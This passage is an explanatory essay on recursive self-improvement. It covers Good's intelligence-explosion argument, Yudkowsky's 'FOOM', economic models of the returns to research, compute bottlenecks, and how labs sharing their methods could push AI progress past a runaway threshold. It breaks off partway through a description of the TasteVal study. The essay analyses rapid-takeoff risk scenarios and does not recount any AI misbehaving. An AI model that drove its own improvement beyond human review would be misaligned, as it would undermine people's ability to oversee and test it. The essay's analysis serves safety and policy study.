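# Self-improving AI and freely available algorithms: could AI progress run away, and could limits on sharing prevent it?

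## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does it mean for an algorithm to be freely available?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. For half a century it was mostly a thought experiment that interested a few computer scientists and philosophers, but it is now a practical matter for the companies that train the most capable models. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a company that already hands a growing share of its development work to AI. The term "recursive self-improvement" then "erupted on social media", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

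If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, AI could improve faster than people can test it or respond to what it does. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. Openness matters because much of what makes AI better is knowledge, which is easy to copy. Researchers publish methods, post code and sometimes release whole models for anyone to download. Some people who fear an intelligence explosion want to limit this sharing. Others think limits would fail, or would leave a few companies in control of a technology that is still dangerous.

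### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, finds the idea in a 1959 paper by Good. The timeline also lists Alan Turing as a forerunner, because he thought in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they began to think. Good (1965) later introduced the name "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that such machines would design all later machines.

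Good's central passage is only a few lines long. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes it in *The Singularity* (2010) and supplies the fourth step below, which Good left to the reader.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human can.
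4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it can design something better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, so the step repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but the argument does not depend on the date. It depends on an unstated premise about how much each machine improves on the last and how long each improvement takes.

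Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, so that one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the next 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good's reasoning requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first maker. With a steady gain of 10 percent, the fiftieth machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first maker.

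The time each improvement takes matters as much as its size. If each of those fifty generations took ten years, nobody would call the result an explosion. Chalmers treats speed as a separate idea, the "speed explosion". If AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and then run on the faster computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the series somewhere. Good's argument therefore requires that better machines keep finding improvements that are large enough and come quickly enough. Economists have since turned this premise into a mathematical condition.

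The premise could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if a more intelligent system is no better at designing other systems. Chalmers partly answers the worry about design skill by arguing that the process does not require general intelligence. It requires only an ability that, as it increases, helps to build systems with still more of it, and programming ability is one of his candidates. An AI that excelled at AI research and little else could therefore start the process. Its other abilities might or might not rise too, and Chalmers thinks this could differ from one ability to another.

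His conclusion also has a condition, "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones: disasters, lack of motivation, or active prevention. A law against certain research would be a defeater, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think people could halt the process.

### Yudkowsky and the name

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. Ord traces it to Yudkowsky's book-length work *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which also uses the term "recursive self-enhancement". Yudkowsky also coined "seed AI", according to the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these debates took place. A seed AI is an initial system that people design so that it can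 improve itself.

Good began with a machine that already outdid every human at everything. Yudkowsky advised safety researchers to assume that even a system without general intelligence might begin open-ended self-improvement, and that it might reach superintelligence in weeks or hours. This assumption was deliberately pessimistic, but Yudkowsky also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

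He went further in a December 2008 post. As *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes it, a process that is good at developing other processes should, when someone applies it to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion. He thought progress at a human-like pace was the least likely outcome. The intuition is that human technology has grown while human brains have stayed much the same, whereas in a self-improving AI every gain also improves the system that produces the gains. AI has since begun to contribute to its own development without flatlining or exploding, but this isn't a clean test of the claim because people still direct the work.

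Yudkowsky later described the intelligence explosion as a matter of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". As with investing money, the question is how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to make more. This is a better question than whether a machine can design a better machine, because machines could do that without causing dramatic change.

### Three meanings of one phrase

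People use "recursive self-improvement" to describe at least three different situations, and much of the disagreement about whether it has arrived comes from confusing them.

The oldest picture of recursive self-improvement is a program that rewrites itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a modest example, in which a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20 percent gain and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program gets faster, but it does not learn new ways of making programs faster. Yampolskiy calls a system recursive only if it "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory might qualify, but buying more memory does not.

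A more ambitious design, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, rewrites its code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. When Chalmers wrote, nobody had built one, and he saw large practical obstacles. Today's leading models do not work this way. Their abilities are stored in billions of learned numbers, and improving them substantially usually requires more training or a new model.

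In what Yampolskiy calls "indirect" improvement, AI helps people build the next model. In 2015 he was reluctant to count this as self-improvement, because the human scientists involved did not change. AI companies now work this way. Anthropic reports that its engineers still set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Claude writes code and runs experiments, while people decide which problems are worth the effort and which results to trust.

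Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI building its successor with no human help, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's piece, on the prospect that each version of Claude could build the next without people taking part. Scientific American's coverage of the same announcement described successors that arrive "with little human input".

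AI development that needs even a little human work can speed up much less than development that needs none. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, the whole process would go only ten times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this limit on processes in which only some parts speed up. Anthropic has already met a version of it, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

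Ord uses the term most broadly. It covers everything from mostly human work to fully automated work, whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains grow explosively or taper off. This usage is preferable because it doesn't settle by definition how the process will end. But it allows a company to be engaged in recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense while truthfully denying that it has reached it in Anthropic's.

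### What goes into a model

A current AI model is a large neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that it learns from examples. To produce the weights, a developer needs algorithms (the layout of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights), data, and chips to do the arithmetic. Training compute is the computation used to train the model itself. Developers also need experimental compute to find out which ideas are worth using, often by testing them on smaller models.

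Engineering know-how is harder to define. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs because of a single obscure debugging setting. Claude found the cause in about two hours, while the company would have expected the work to take two or three days. No machine learning paper would have helped much, and large training runs involve many such problems.

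Mixture-of-experts, which Anthropic counts among the few "eureka" moments in AI's recent history, is an example of an algorithm that reduces the computation needed to train a model. In an ordinary network, every part works on every fragment of text. A mixture-of-experts network has layers made of several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each fragment. If there are eight equal experts and the router selects two, those layers do about a quarter of the arithmetic they would do with all eight running, though all eight can still store what they learn. The saving for a model of equal quality is less than fourfold, because a network that uses all its parts every time tends to learn somewhat more.

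Researchers describe such gains as improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. When efficiency doubles, a training run that needed 10,000 chips for three months needs 5,000 for the same three months. Anyone who learns the method gets the same reduction in compute without running the experiments that led to it.

AI systems can find some efficiency improvements themselves. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these are not real-world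 training speed-ups, since the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

### Degrees of availability

An algorithm can be "freely available" in several ways, and some leave the recipient much more work than others. Suppose one company has just invented mixture-of-experts.

While the method is secret, rivals see only a model that is unusually cheap for its quality. They can infer that a better method exists, which helps somewhat, but they have to search for it with their own researchers and experimental compute.

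A **published idea** spares other developers most of the search, but it does not give them a working system. For example, the router in a mixture-of-experts model tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others learn very little unless engineers find a way to balance the load. A paper may explain this correction carefully, mention it in half a sentence, or leave it out. Other developers still have to write the code and rediscover whatever the paper omits.

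**Published code** removes that problem, at least on a small scale. A competent programmer can run the method the same day and read every detail, but still lacks the data, the chips, and the experience of what breaks when code that ran well on eight chips is run on ten thousand.

**Downloadable weights** contain the result of somebody else's training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can skip the expensive training run and adapt the model with a much smaller one. They can learn from the files how many experts the network has, but not what data it was trained on, how the developer ordered the training, or which attempts failed, so they can use the model without knowing how to make its successor.

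Keeping back parts of the recipe may be less of a barrier to recursive self-improvement than it looks. A published method gives the recipient a better design, whereas someone with the weights of a model that can do AI research can run as many copies as the available chips allow and set them to work on the missing parts.

A **full recipe with data** includes the weights, the training code, the settings and the training data. The recipient can rebuild the model from scratch and change any step. They still need chips, the electricity to run them, and people (or AI systems) who can manage a large training run.

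These degrees of availability can't be strictly ranked, because a company can release a model's weights while keeping its training method secret, or publish the method while keeping the weights secret. None of them provides chips, but a more efficient algorithm reduces the number a recipient needs.

The first question is whether the self-improvement loop can run away, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. The second is whether making algorithms freely available lets more people start such a loop, or whether a lack of chips and know-how keeps that number small whatever anyone publishes.

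## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it fizzle out?

AI that can do research adds to the effort behind the next improvement. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder. Whether self-improvement runs away depends on which effect is stronger. Economists studied these two effects in human research long before AI could do research, and many current models of self-improving AI adapt their equations.

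### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research effort. The model has one equation:

speed of improvement in A = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. In practice λ is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises.

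Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is a constant × L^λ ÷ A^β. If the research team stays the same size, growth slows as A rises, so steady growth requires a growing team. This fits the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research effort.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If total effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles twice a year, r is 2.

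Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Efficiency then determines the size of the workforce, because a method that halves the computation a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies. L becomes proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes a constant × A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is greater than 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is less than 1, growth slows, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

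Ideas can keep getting harder to find throughout an acceleration. The workforce only has to grow faster than the difficulty does.

### A worked example

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that λ is 1, so twice as many AI researchers do twice as much. The table shows what happens next for three values of r.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
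| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | about 1,020 years | 10 years | about 40 months |

The workforce doubles at every step. When r is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in about 70 percent of the time. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers need twice as long.

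The doublings in the last column get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. On a graph, efficiency climbs towards a vertical line at that point, called a vertical asymptote. Some economists define an intelligence explosion this way.

The example exaggerates the speed-up by assuming that λ is 1. AI researchers would duplicate some work and have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, combine both effects into one exponent, with a central guess of 0.3. With that exponent and r still at 2, the doublings take 12, 10.8, 9.7 and 8.8 months, and the whole series takes about ten years instead of three and a half. Progress still speeds up, because that depends on r, but the lower exponent makes it speed up more gradually.

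### What is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several such estimates.

Its main evidence comes from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of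 logic problem.

A cruder calculation covers algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4.

These figures mostly measure how efficiently a system can do something it could already do, not whether it gains new abilities. They also leave out techniques that improve a model after its main training. Forethought thinks each omission could mean the true r is up to twice as high, and puts the current value at roughly 1 to 4.

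But all this progress happened while researchers were getting more chips. They could run more experiments every year, and each increase in computing scale opened up new easy improvements to look for. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to roughly 0.5 to 2 if the number of chips is fixed, which allows either a fizzle or a runaway.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to narrow this down a few months later, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the image-recognition figure of 1.4 and adjusted it step by step:

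- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce a more capable model.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training.
- They lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of computing to explore.
- They lowered it to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen as software improves.

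Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1.

The data may be too poor to support this conclusion. The final estimate of 1.2 is close to the measured 1.4 only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold. One of them lowers the estimate from 3 to 1.7 by replacing Epoch's estimate that image-recognition efficiency doubled every nine months with OpenAI's estimate of 16 months. The same proportional cut applied to the measured 1.4 would reduce r to 0.8.

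The measure of effort is weak too, since a count of researchers doesn't account for how good they are or what equipment they have. Image recognition may also be a poor guide to the language models that now do AI research. Data on language models don't settle the matter, because Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of total algorithmic progress that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. For the same growth in effort, the higher figure gives an r almost twice as large as the lower one.

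Forethought warns about "garbage in, garbage out", but the evidence does show that r could realistically be above 1, because it seems to have been for several kinds of software. The evidence doesn't show whether r would be above or below 1 once AI does all AI research.

### How fast and how far?

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate what would happen after AI took over AI research. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed from then on.

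Two other guesses matter a great deal. The first is how much faster software would improve once AIs started doing the research. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based partly on a survey of five human AI researchers. The second is how much room for improvement would be left. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 calculations, against an estimated 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. This suggests that efficiency could improve 10,000-fold before it matched human learning. They then list ways to do better than the human brain, such as more relevant training data, and estimate a total possible gain of between a million and 10^16 times. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches this limit, so every acceleration eventually ends.

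They conclude that there is about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, including gains from additional chips. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT.

Most of the speed in a typical run comes from the initial jump, when a huge AI workforce replaces a small human one. The feedback loop contributes less, because with the median values each doubling is only about 3 percent shorter than the one before, and r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit. If the initial jump is doubtful, then so is the forecast, whatever the value of r.

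It also means that progress could be very fast even as it fizzles out. If software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Forethought compares this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes partly from more and better chips. Progress would slow throughout, but it would start from AI that could already do the work of AI researchers.

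### When AI does only part of the work

The test of whether r is above 1 applies only if AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions. They break the loop into links and ask how strongly each link responds to the one before.

Economists measure such responses with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If 1 percent more capability adds 0.5 percent to research effort, the elasticity is 0.5. To find the strength of a whole loop, you multiply the elasticities along it. With fixed chips, progress accelerates if

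r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 2 and a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent. People still do much of the research, so a 1 percent gain in capability adds only 0.5 percent to research effort. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the loop fizzles even though r is well above 1. If AI takes over more of the work and the 0.5 rises to 0.7, the product becomes 1.12 and progress accelerates.

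The loop could therefore start to accelerate before AI does all the research. If new ideas are hard enough to find, it could also fail to accelerate even after AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the product is below 1 in 2026 but rising.

The same method can include loops that run through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which help make better AI. These loops make acceleration easier to reach than with a fixed number of chips, though Cunningham and colleagues expect them to work more slowly than the research loop.

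### Growth spurts

Elasticities can change as AI improves, so an acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and give two reasons to expect one.

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others, and Amdahl's law then limits the overall gain. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Progress could look explosive for a while and then stop at a factor of two, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

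Some parts also have a low limit on how much they can improve. For example, if the programs that tell a chip how to carry out its arithmetic already use half of the chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Other kinds of algorithm have already improved by factors of a thousand or more and may still improve a lot.

AI probably helps most where it can check its results with little time and computing power, such as when making a finished model run faster. Testing a new design for a whole model takes far more of both. A short burst of progress is therefore most likely in work with clear scores and quick tests, and it would be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

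### Narrow and broad acceleration

Chalmers pointed out that AI could get better at AI research without getting better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which add to economic output. Only the narrow capabilities appear in their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate.

Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in most jobs rose at an ordinary pace. This would happen if successive efficiency gains did less and less for broad capabilities, perhaps because there was too little good training data for those capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to be strongest in software, games, mathematics and other work where answers are easy to check. Economic statistics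 might show little sign of it at first.

Ord gives an example of how a narrow measure can mislead. Suppose we measure an AI system by the average time between its mistakes on a set of tasks. Once the system stops making mistakes, this number becomes infinite. But the system has only reached a score of 100 percent, and it may still be poor at anything outside the test.

However, a narrow acceleration might spread to other areas. An AI system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. The danger of a narrow acceleration depends heavily on how likely such spillovers are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

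### Can growth really approach infinity?

When r is 2 in the worked example, the twentieth doubling takes about 12 hours and the thirtieth about 23 minutes. The model is clearly wrong by then. The usual explanation is that software would approach a limit on how good it can be. Ord has a different objection, which would apply even without such a limit.

In practice, self-improvement happens in steps, because someone has to find a better method, train a model with it and put the new model to work. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of these steps the generation time. Jones's equation instead treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next.

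If every trip around the self-improvement loop takes at least a month, at most 41 trips fit into 41 months. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is also finite, however large the gains are. Growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the time per trip approaches zero.

Capability reaches a vertical asymptote only if trips around the self-improvement loop shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If each trip takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many fit into a finite time. Adding the same amount of capability on every trip would then be enough to produce an asymptote.

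Ord thinks researchers have neglected a kind of growth that falls between exponential growth and growth with a vertical asymptote. For example, capability might grow by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. This growth would eventually outpace any exponential, and its doubling time would shrink towards zero, but capability would still be finite on every date.

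Models based on Jones's equation can't produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. With AI as the workforce, the speed of improvement in these models is proportional to A raised to some power, and any power above 1 produces an asymptote. If the speed were proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth would be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of its colleagues grew. Such cases are rare when improvement is smooth, but if every cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, no faster-than-exponential growth has an asymptote.

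Each round of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. It might take decades to replace the machines that print today's most advanced chips, but only months to develop a better way to train a model. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are such a small part of the whole that repeatedly improving them would probably soon stop producing gains.

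Training time can shrink to some extent. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can cut its training runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which training had to speed up along with research, and the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. Ord would reply that training time must eventually reach a minimum.

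Both can be right, because the forecast is about a single year and doesn't depend on an asymptote. If, in the earlier example with r at 2, each trip round the loop doubles efficiency and can't take less than a month, the doublings shorten as before until efficiency has risen 256-fold, after about 38 months. From then on, efficiency doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth but still multiplies it by about 4,000 every year. Ord accepts that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

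Ord's argument matters more for anyone trying to predict a runaway. Rising growth rates don't prove that an asymptote lies ahead. Measurements over a limited period can't show how the process will end, because returns may improve or worsen later. The results are also very sensitive to small changes in r near the threshold, where the estimates lie. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, which are easier to observe than r.

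### The effect of sharing improvements

The length of the development cycle is also central to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026). The model borrows the idea from the study of epidemics that a disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. Similarly, each gain in AI's research ability leads to further gains in the next cycle, and the loop amplifies itself if those further gains are larger than the original one, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research.

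If this reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow by at most about 1.5 times per cycle, or 2.25 times a year. More money and researchers can bring the loop closer to that limit but not past it. The number can fall below 1 again as ideas run out, then rise when a new approach to AI leads to more ideas.

Burtsev's model also implies that two laboratories can amplify their gains by sharing methods, even if neither could do so alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement in either laboratory leads to another 0.7 units there. Both are below the threshold of 1, so improvement in each would fizzle out on its own. If they publish their methods, and each unit of improvement in one also leads to 0.4 units in the other, the combined number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is above the threshold.

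These numbers are invented, and Burtsev's are also illustrative, because nobody has measured how much one laboratory's improvements speed up another's research. The effect would be weaker if the laboratories tended to discover the same things independently, since a published method is of little use to a laboratory that already has it. But the example shows that a group of companies that learn from one another could cross the threshold before any single company does, so it isn't enough to check each company separately.

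## Would a fixed supply of chips stop the feedback loop?

A laboratory that learns a method from a rival still needs chips to test it and build on it. If AI researchers could find better algorithms mostly by thinking, anyone with a capable model, the published methods and a modest number of chips could run the self-improvement loop. But if finding them takes thousands of large experiments, only the owners of large computing clusters could run the loop, and free algorithms would help everyone else much less.

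AI companies use their computing power as if experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments.

According to the argument that a fixed supply of chips would stop the loop, AI researchers could design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but once every experiment is as useful as it can be, adding researchers would achieve nothing. Each new improvement also takes more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, progress would then slow down however many AI researchers there were.

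### How well can thinking replace chips?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this argument with a formula that economists use for factories and whole economies:

pace of progress = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute and L is research labour. Both equal 1 today, so the pace is also 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much of the work depends on compute. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because it assumes replacing one with the other is equally easy whatever the mix.

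If ρ is negative, adding labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. With equal weights (a = 0.5), K fixed at 1 and ρ at −0.2, the term L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows indefinitely. That leaves 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32, so an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. If ρ is −0.5, the limit is 2^2, or 4 times today's pace.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
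|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |

The choice of ρ makes a modest difference at first and a much larger one later. Estimates from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. A well-known estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, would put it at about 6 times today's pace.

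The weight on compute matters almost as much, and equal weights are only a convenient assumption. If companies spend sensibly, the weight on compute should roughly match its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest a weight of about two thirds on compute. With ρ at −0.2, that weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

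The formula also changes the test for acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If ρ is above 0, the test is still whether r, the returns to research, exceeds 1. If ρ is 0, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If ρ is below 0, growth can't keep accelerating unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because a human research team of constant size could then produce an explosion by itself.

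But a negative ρ doesn't rule out a large burst of progress. A company that reached even half of the 32-fold ceiling would make 16 months of progress every month until ideas became too hard to find.

### What four companies bought

Economists can estimate how easily a company replaces one input with another by looking at what it buys when prices change. Whitfill and Wu did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

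They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per employee by σ percent. Labour runs into a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

In their first version, the input is computing power itself. It became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ is estimated at 2.58. At that value, labour and chips could easily replace each other, so a fixed supply of chips would not hold back the loop.

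In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Leading models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding experiments.

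The two versions give opposite answers because one uses compute as the input and the other uses large experiments. Compute took a growing share of the companies' budgets over the decade. In the first version, this means the companies bought more compute as it became cheaper, which one would expect if compute could replace staff. In the second, it means they spent more on large experiments even though these had become expensive, which one would expect if the companies couldn't do without them.

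One reason to prefer the second version is that accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input. But the second version depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3, from press reporting on OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and then estimated how companies respond to the price of those experiments.

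The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute went to experiments is also hard to reconcile with a 1 to 3 ratio. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it was the same every year, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both results. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

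### Can better research make up for missing chips?

Davidson accepts that ρ may be negative but thinks that figures from other industries make chips look like a tighter limit than they are. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an AI takeover of research could multiply labour by thousands. If the formula gives labour and capital equal weights, doubling the labour raises the pace by 41 percent if ρ is 0, by 40 percent if it is −0.2 and by 37 percent if it is −0.5. Noisy measurements could hardly distinguish these cases, although the first has no ceiling and the last has a ceiling of 4. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of a low ceiling, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is high.

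The estimates also come from adding workers, not from making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times. If that is right, the ceiling can't be 4, but none of the researchers has seen this happen.

Companies can also reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but over the years it can find ways of working that need more people and fewer machines, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0 than short-run ones. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, and proposes several ways they might do it.

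Better algorithms are one way around a fixed supply of chips, but only for experiments on older models. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But a company that doubles its efficiency will also train a better model on the same chips, and an experiment using 1 percent of that model's training compute takes as much compute as before. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu point out.

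Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This would be strong evidence if the measured progress consisted of new discoveries, but much of that progress may have come from using more compute.

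AI could also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same second AI system wrote the code in every trial. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, also worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments.

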